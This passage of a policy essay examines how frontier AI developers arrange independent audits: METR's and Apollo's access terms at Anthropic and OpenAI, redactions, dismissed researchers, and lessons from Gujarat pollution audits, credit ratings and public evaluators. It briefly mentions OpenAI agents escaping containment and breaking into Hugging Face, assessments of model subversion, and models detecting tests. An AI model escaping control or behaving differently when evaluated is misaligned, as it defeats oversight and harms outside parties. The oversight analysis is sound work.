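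Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. It says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited rights. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, is among these partners, so it is less free to publish than METR, which Anthropic does not pay. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into.

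METR's team has office space, company laptops and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. It worries that model designs could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic generally tries to share even design details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

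The six researchers also work in isolation from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it can keep researchers from sharing relevant knowledge with each other. For example, if one developer told METR that a safeguard was impractical, a METR researcher who had seen that safeguard working at a competitor might be unable to tell the team.

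Like Krell, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. METR may also have got good terms partly because it had more bargaining power than most evaluators will have. Amodei had named METR as a suitable evaluator in his September essay, so a failure to agree would have embarrassed Anthropic.

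### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a limited question. Apollo will assess the four claims about subversion. OpenAI will give it relevant code and data, reinforcement learning records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and access to partly trained versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data look bad.

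METR will examine one large reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, sample the model at different stages, and read transcripts and monitoring records, according to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Transluce will check OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

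Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the agreements fall well short of that. According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

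OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the claims they are assessing.

Ahmad's description may be accurate, and the access may be enough to test the four claims, but it is less suited to finding problems that nobody thought to put in the contract. Employees often know about such problems, and an evaluator who reads their everyday messages can learn what to ask. Mowshowitz's verdict is similarly mixed. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

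Apollo faces a further restriction when it publishes. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for three days during training. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

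There is a reasonable case for attestation, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and the public can later hold OpenAI to a formal statement. But by asking for one, Apollo reveals what it has heard. If only three people on the approved list knew about the gap, OpenAI could easily guess who had mentioned it. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking for the logs of the whole training run instead of about those three days.

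The next table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic. It also includes METR's separate study of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, which had different rules.

| Clause | METR's team inside Anthropic | METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | How much progress has sped up, and how much of this is due to AI | Four claims about subversion by models |
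| Team | Six people | About 2.5 full-time people for 11 weeks | Six people for four months |
| Material the developer can withhold | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Items it considers too sensitive | Material it cannot share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | About 15 interviews, with some topics excluded | Approved staff only; publication requires attestation or independent evidence |
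| Developer's power over the report | No veto; redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Could redact anything non-public | May request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Can dispute them publicly without revealing the content | Can say whether they occurred and whether findings depended on them | Can explain how they affect its conclusions |

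### Staff who talk to evaluators

On October 9, about five weeks before it announced these agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Balesni and Korbak believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job but that the company objected to the manner of communication, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

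OpenAI disputes this, saying that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that working with independent safety organisations remains a core part of its safety work. It later reached an agreement with METR, the evaluator at the centre of the dispute, which shows that it did not cut METR off.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a rule on confidential information while trying in good faith to help an evaluator, and the company could punish the breach without wanting to suppress the message. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without seeing the rules, the messages and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff.

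Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Whoever is right, an employee who doesn't know which conversations are safe will probably say less to an evaluator, even in an approved interview. OpenAI's list of approved staff gives the people on it some certainty, but may make everyone else more cautious. Anthropic's policy of encouraging staff to share is better for evaluators if staff also have a written assurance that the company won't punish them for honest answers.

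### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, for a total of six or seven person-months, about a quarter of the person-months Apollo plans to work at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was unpaid, as usual, and used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data.

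The team saw a great deal of sensitive material. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing use, headcount, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. The team often met with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

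METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about this several times during the study.

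METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. According to the summary of the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

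The redactions affect some findings more than others, and readers can still examine the benchmark analysis in reasonable detail. It gives a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A sceptic can use these numbers to argue that METR's headline figure is too high.

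The finding about bottlenecks is much harder for readers to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, yet it matters most for predicting what happens next. Readers also depend heavily on METR's judgement to interpret what employees said. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is hard to compare with a twofold increase in the pace of progress, and METR found such reports difficult to interpret.

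Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He added that METR had formed its conclusions completely independently, and that many of them matched his own.

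McCandlish's argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets because a detailed explanation of how to double the speed of AI research could do harm, and METR could still publish its most important conclusions. Its weakness is that Anthropic alone decided which details were dangerous. A redaction could protect the public, protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, or hide a weak argument, and readers cannot tell which.

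The headline is also not a very hard test of Anthropic's openness, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors might well welcome news that its products were improving twice as fast.

### What private access revealed

A companion review gives better evidence that METR's access was worth having. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

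The public report gave the factor only as below two, which could mean 1.3 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion, which an outsider with only the public report could not have reached with much confidence.

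METR had also criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, in its review of the equivalent section of the February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR considered the report's own evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the report.

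METR's approach to publishing that review is worth copying. Anthropic planned to change its report in response, so METR released two reviews, one of the original text and one of the expected revision, with an appendix on the differences. If METR had published only the second, readers would have seen it nearly agreeing with Anthropic, with little sign of the mistakes it had found. Developers normally see drafts before publication, so any audit contract should let the auditor publish its first conclusions as well as its final ones.

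### Trade secrets and findings that others can check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that most companies' claims are too vague to verify. Published evidence would let scientists outside the industry form their own views and judge the evaluators, and that scrutiny would make it harder for developers to get away with hiring friendly ones. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists similarly told Johnson that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can assess the quality of the work.

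Cotra also wants companies to learn from each other's safety work. Legal and social reasons make it difficult for competitors to share details privately, so they read one another's public reports. This is useful if a report explains how to monitor an AI agent, but McCandlish worries that competitors would read about faster training methods just as carefully. The two arguments conflict mainly when the same evidence bears on both safety and speed, as most of the evidence in METR's study did.

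METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows that investigators can publish more when the subject is an incident. OpenAI asked METR to explain how its models had escaped containment and reached the open internet, and METR took no payment for the work. METR's report included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code. Cotra thinks that a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as METR can.

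The difference from the Anthropic study is understandable. Competitors can learn little about training a better model from a record of what agents did on certain days, and the victim already knew part of the story. Facts about conduct, such as whether a company skipped a test or ignored an alarm, are usually of little use to competitors too, so a developer should need a stronger reason to redact them than to redact training details. Some security facts are an exception, because describing a hole in a monitoring system before the company has fixed it would help attackers. Delaying publication until the repair is finished would normally be enough.

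Stronger publication rights can also reduce access. Anthropic might not have shown METR its training metrics if it had not been allowed to redact them. A contract that banned all redactions could lead a company to withhold anything important from the evaluator, so it is often better to accept redactions and appoint someone who can check them.

That person would read both versions and report whether each redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text. METR (2026) did something similar in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, when it read the unredacted text and judged the company's redactions on four criteria, including their scope. But that report was Anthropic's, and a different organisation would be a more convincing judge when Anthropic redacts a report by METR.

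Legislators could also ask to see the evidence, and Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full METR report. A subpoena might settle one dispute, but it would probably make developers less willing to share documents with evaluators afterwards, so giving regulators a routine right to read unredacted reports would be less disruptive.

### How the agreements compare with AEF-1 and the researchers' letter

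Evaluators and researchers have tried to set common terms so that developers cannot choose whichever evaluator asks for the least. For example, AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, has a guideline of 20 business days for an evaluation. The evaluators who wrote it benefit from longer and better-equipped assignments, but a shared minimum also makes it easier for a small organisation to refuse a bad offer.

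More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 that, according to Johnson, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to meaningfully disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. It also calls for developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees. The signatories include a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. This is probably the same letter that AFP described when it had just over 100 signatures. AFP's account says the letter also objected to evaluators who have other significant business with developers.

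| Agreement | Full editorial control | Access like the developer's safety staff | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Mostly; Anthropic can redact narrow categories | Nearly; a few categories are off limits | Mostly met; METR takes no fee but uses free tokens |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not met; Anthropic must approve publication | Not met; SecureBio reviews one chapter | Depends on who pays for the review |
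| Accenture at Anthropic | Not met; publication rights are limited | Not met; access is limited | Not met; Accenture also sells Anthropic's products |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Partly met; OpenAI can redact evidence and decline attestations | Not met; Apollo meets approved staff and has no Slack | Partly met; staff with a financial interest stay off, but selling Watcher to OpenAI would create a new tie |

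OpenAI's other three agreements also provide too little access, since none of the assessors can read Slack and each has a narrow scope. Goodfire has the weakest claim to independence, because it will mostly advise the people whose work it examines. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meets the letter's request for several groups with equal access. Anthropic gives one evaluator nearly what the letter asks for and the others much less, while OpenAI has admitted four groups on restricted terms.

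The longer projects easily meet AEF-1's guideline on time. METR's study at Anthropic lasted about 55 business days, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI will be longer. SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model lasted four days, far short of the guideline.

The letter's demand for full editorial control probably goes too far if it rules out every redaction. Hospital records, passwords and unrepaired security flaws should stay out of any public report. METR's terms at Anthropic are a more practical model, although outsiders won't know how narrow the redaction categories are until METR's embedded team publishes its first full report. Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, so another study of research speed could still lose much of its evidence to redaction.

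### Terms to settle before the work starts

From 2028, the Illinois Act will strengthen auditors' access, but the developer will still choose the auditor and redact the public copy. A buyer or regulator can ask for several terms that the 2026 agreements contain only in part:

- The auditor may publish a list of the records and interviews it requested, with the developer's reason for each refusal.
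- The contract names the categories that the developer may redact, and gives it a short deadline. METR published its study a week after finishing work at Anthropic, so redaction need not take months.
- Employees may speak to the auditor privately, and the developer promises in writing not to punish them for honest answers.
- The developer cannot end access early without giving notice and a public reason.

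A notice period for withdrawing access matters most when a draft is unfavourable. A developer that can take back the auditor's laptops the next morning has little need for a veto over publication, because the auditor would lose the chance to confirm its findings. Three months' notice would usually give the auditor time to finish the work, but the developer could still choose not to invite the same auditor back the following year.

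## Deciding who appoints and pays auditors

A good contract protects an auditor only until it ends, after which the developer can hire someone more agreeable. One remedy is for somebody other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor. The best evidence for this comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where independent selection and payment, together with repeat checks, made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading was within the legal limit. Frontier AI has far fewer auditors and clients than Gujarat, and no measurement as simple to repeat as a chimney reading. A levy of $6 million a year on each of five developers would pay for about 45 auditors, but choosing an audit firm at random makes little difference when only two are eligible.

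### Ways to appoint and pay

| Arrangement | Independence | Supply of auditors | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Weak, because the auditor wants to return | Grows as fast as developers are willing to pay | Work can start as soon as the two agree | Market price, which competition may push below the cost of good work |
| Developers pay into a pool and someone else assigns | Strong if developers cannot leave the pool | New firms get work without a developer's favour | Slow to set up, then quick if the draw happens early | Audit fees, administration and repeat checks |
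| Levy funds a public evaluator | Free of commercial pressure, open to political pressure | Limited by public pay | Years to build a large team | Salaries, even in quiet years |
| Donors pay | No client fees, but donors may own shares in a developer | Depends on donors' interests | Quick once the money is in the bank | Free to developers and taxpayers |
| Insurers pay | Good for losses the policy covers | Could bring in risk specialists | Slow, because insurers have few past claims to learn from | Part of the premium |
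| Customers pay | Mixed, because some want a cheap certificate | Large businesses could fund a lot of work | Slow to organise | Each customer gains by letting others pay |

Brundage and colleagues discuss most of these alternatives to payment by the developer but do not recommend a particular one, because they found little evidence on how well any works.

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays it. If a developer could spend money from a shared fund on any auditor it liked, it could still look for a lenient one. Direct payment by the developer would matter much less if the state picked the auditor and set the fee.

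Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance for this reason. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. With a limit of $1 billion, it would lose no more from a $200 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one. Insurers also compete for business, so a developer might shop for a lenient insurer instead of a lenient auditor.

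Customers are a less promising source of money. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that people who buy a building want strict fire standards because they don't want it to burn down. But some buyers of AI might prefer a developer that does the minimum on safety, taking this as a sign that it is focusing on useful features. Much of the harm from a serious accident would also fall on people who weren't customers.

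### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced outside environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, sampled air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, auditors and people at the plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The average price was 24,000 rupees,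 while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. In a report for the funder 3ie (2013), the same researchers say that several of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because accurate reports did not pay.

The researchers and the board tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that required a private auditor in two industrial regions. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

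- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

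Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors cheated by reporting readings just under the limit. For airborne particles, auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of readings in that range, but repeat checks found only 19% there. Under the new system, auditors reported 39% in that range, compared with 14% in repeat checks, so some false reporting continued.

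Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully on plants assigned to them at random than on plants that had hired them. This matters when choosing an AI auditor because it suggests that a firm's honesty about one client is a poor guide to its honesty about another that hires it on different terms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group make the effect look larger, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings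 within the legal limit barely changed.

The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. The board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. A related experiment more than doubled government inspections at some plants. According to preliminary results in the 3ie report, the board cited these plants more often, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly.

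The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Without assignment, plants paying a fixed fee could still shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors facing repeat checks could still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Auditors in the new system reported noticeably more pollution as soon as accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence of its effect. This evidence is weaker than the main results because all of these auditors started receiving accuracy pay at the same time.

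Doing the audits properly cost about $400 more per plant each year, and the repeat checks added $180. Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019). J-PAL reports that software then began assigning auditors across the state, so neither auditors nor officials could influence who audited which plant. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit, according to J-PAL.

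### Which parts carry over to AI

Assigning auditors to AI developers and paying them a fixed fee should help for the same reasons as in Gujarat. An auditor has less to gain from leniency if the developer cannot dismiss it and its fee does not depend on what it finds. A fixed fee would also stop audit firms from winning contracts by offering cheaper, less thorough audits, which could easily happen in Illinois because the Act sets no minimum amount of work.

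These changes would probably affect some AI auditors more than others. The researchers expected their reform to matter less for plants in Gujarat's top category of polluters, whose auditors were mostly large nonprofit institutions with reputations to protect and less need for the business. METR, which takes no fees from developers, is more like those institutions than the private firms in the experiment. Assigning auditors would therefore probably improve a consulting firm's audits more than METR's.

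Repeat checks carry over only partly to AI audits. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model, or confirm that each test report predates the release, but it cannot measure whether a developer was right to call the risk of sabotage low. Two good auditors might disagree about that, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward the first for guessing what the second will think. A pool could pay bonuses for accurate factual findings and have the second team review the reasoning without affecting pay.

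AI auditors also have few clients, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Gujarat's auditors took thousands of readings, enough to rank the auditors by accuracy. An AI auditor with two clients a year produces too few results to be ranked this way. If both its reports are mild, the auditor may be lenient, or its clients may be the two most careful developers.

Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run their cleaning equipment for the day. Frontier developers could prepare similarly, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Auditors can partly get around this by choosing ordinary working days themselves and examining the records from those days.

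Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the board could shut plants down. If an adverse AI audit has no consequences, assigning the auditor may improve the reports but change little else. The requirement to submit an audit also needs to be enforced. In a typical year, about 30% of the plants in Gujarat submitted no audit, and many of those plants were not punished.

### How banks shopped for credit ratings

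Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, banks packaged loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. Scholl writes that if an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to comply would have immediately lost its share of a booming market, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) quotes a Senate report in which a Moody's executive said the errors made the company look incompetent, or "like we sold our soul to the devil for revenue," or both.

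Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang found that, within one rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

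In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required issuers to pay for ratings up front. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 increased the rating agencies' legal liability and limited the other services they could sell to clients. The Act also nearly introduced a system for assigning agencies to complex securities, so that issuers could not choose them. The U.S. Code (2010) required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the conflict of interest and then create this system. The SEC could avoid this if it decided that another system would serve the public better, as Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains.

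In December 2012, the SEC's staff sent Congress a report with three options, which the law firm Orrick lists as an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme, and other ways of paying credit rating agencies. The staff recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held the following May. As far as the public record shows, the SEC never set up the assignment system.

Studies of Dodd–Frank disagree about whether ratings improved.

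| Study | What it found after Dodd–Frank |
|---|---|
| Dimitrov, Palia and Tang | No evidence of more accurate corporate bond ratings |
| Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam | More informative ratings, except for highly complex assets |
| Ahmed, Wang and Xu | Ratings that predicted defaults better |

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) tested whether the Dodd-Frank Act had disciplined credit rating agencies. According to the CFA Institute's summary, *Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings after the law passed, and their downgrades became less informative to investors. The effect was strongest in industries where the two largest agencies had the most reason to protect their reputations. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by becoming more pessimistic rather than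 more accurate.

Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that rating agencies relied more on verifiable figures from companies' accounts, which explained at least part of the improvement in predicting defaults. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, measured how market prices responded to rating changes. They linked the lack of improvement for complex assets to rating shopping and to agencies' strategic decisions.

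These results suggest that harsher penalties help most where an outsider can check the figures. Frontier models are more like the complex assets, which are harder to check. AI auditors who feared lawsuits might focus on tests with clear scores and avoid harder questions, such as whether a model is hiding something. They might also issue so many warnings that readers ignored them. None of the three studies tested what would happen if issuers could no longer choose their raters.

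### Competing licensed assessors

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed combining private expertise with public authority, using attacks on the AI models in commercial drones as an example. A later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), would require developers to buy oversight from a government-licensed private regulator. The government would set the required level of safety, and private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve it. Clark worked at OpenAI in 2020 and is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

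Fathom's plan for independent verification organisations (IVOs) is similar but voluntary. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and greater legal clarity. The developer, the tester and the standard-setter are separate bodies. Being voluntary makes the plan easier to pass into law, but developers with something to hide can choose not to take part.

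Scholl objects that an IVO would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and price, because "anything else is bad business." He expects the same result as with credit rating agencies, which also had government approval. He also thinks the only serious penalty an IVO could impose under Fathom's plan would be to withdraw a company's certificate, which would mean losing a client. He doesn't expect the threat of punishment to help much either. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined just $745,000.

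Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, acknowledges the same danger as Scholl, though he has not answered Scholl point by point. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff." In his view, licensing prevents this because the government can hold assessors to account. When lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would license such assessors, Freedman said in a Fathom statement that competing verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes."

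Scholl's argument is stronger as long as the developer chooses the assessor. Disasters are rare, so a lenient assessor could keep a clean record for many years. A licence deters leniency only if somebody regularly examines the assessor's work and is willing to suspend the licence. But the comparison with rating agencies is a little unfair. Kane (2020), an SEC official, notes that Congress first authorised federal registration and oversight of the agencies in 2006, so the system had barely started when the financial crisis began. Their example shows only that a licensing scheme can fail in its first years.

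Scholl also argues that random assignment would remove IVOs' reason to compete, and with it the innovation that Fathom hopes for. This goes too far, because Gujarat's auditors competed for accuracy bonuses even though they could not compete for clients. A pool of AI auditors could similarly give more work to firms whose findings held up when a second team checked them, or to firms that developed better tests. Firms would then try to impress the assigner instead of the developer. The assigner would have more discretion, and so more room for favouritism, but publishing its scoring would at least make it easier to challenge.

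### Public evaluators

A government could do the most important tests itself instead of relying on private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the potential harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, for example, public bodies help develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise the auditors.

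Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit companies' governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's responses. Stein and colleagues note that public bodies are less flexible than private firms, but this matters less in a concentrated industry, because a team of fixed size can plan its year around five developers more easily than around 500.

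The study describes who does the work in each industry but doesn't measure the quality of the audits, so it is better evidence that governments can run such a system than that they should. It also estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Britain is partway to that number. According to Brundage and colleagues, its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the American counterpart has far less.

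One of the main weaknesses of public evaluators is that they cannot match developers' pay. The British institute's top salaries would be hard to raise much without upsetting the rest of the civil service. A levy would supply money, but a government might also have to exempt the institute from pay rules.

They are also exposed to political pressure. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and does not want to slow an industry that is driving the economy. A federal evaluator whose findings would delay a release could expect little support from him. More broadly, Scholl points out that vaccines have become political despite the evidence that they are safe. A levy fixed in law would make it harder for politicians to punish an evaluator through its budget, but they could still replace its director.

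Like a private evaluator, a public one may depend on developers' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with government institutes, while Meta and xAI had been less consistent about outside assessment. A legal right of access would cost little and would probably improve an institute's independence more than a larger budget would.

Until governments have such powers and enough staff, their institutes may be most useful checking other auditors' work. In Gujarat, the colleges that did this had the expertise and no interest in winning the audits themselves. The British institute is in a similar position.

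### A pool for five developers

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggested to Johnson that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. If a law charged Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI $6 million a year each, it would raise $30 million a year, or $27 million after administration costs of 10%. One auditor might cost $500,000 a year including computing and overheads, or about $42,000 a month, as in the earlier estimate for the Apollo project. The pool could pay for 54 people, with 45 doing audits and nine repeating a fifth of that work.

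| Yearly levy per developer | Total | Auditors | People for repeat checks | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $2.5 million | 3.75 | 0.75 | The light yearly check (3.6 people) |
| $3 million | $15 million | 22.5 | 4.5 | Deep audits that take half the expected effort (22) |
| $6 million | $30 million | 45 | 9 | Deep audits in all four areas of risk (44) |
| $12 million | $60 million | 90 | 18 | Deep audits that take twice the expected effort (87) |

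The developers could afford any of these amounts. Even at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, $6 million would be 1.2% of a company's revenue. A levy based on revenue would be fairer to the smallest of the five developers. The largest would pay the most, but it would gain no extra influence if it had no say in how auditors were assigned.

The levy should be compulsory. If developers could leave, each would control 20% of the pool's income, the same share it would provide to an auditor with five equal clients. A developer unhappy with its audit could threaten to withdraw, which would give the pool's managers a reason to send a more lenient firm next time.

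At first, the main constraint would be a shortage of staff rather than money. METR, Apollo and Transluce have roughly 54 technical staff between them, and most of those people have other work. In its early years, the pool might have to save part of the levy or spend it on training.

Now suppose that only three firms, A, B and C, are qualified to audit one of the developers, and that C is ineligible because the developer owns some of its shares. The draw is then between A and B. The next table assumes that every eligible firm has an equal chance each year. For comparison, it includes a case with 27 firms, the number that worked in Gujarat's new system in its second year.

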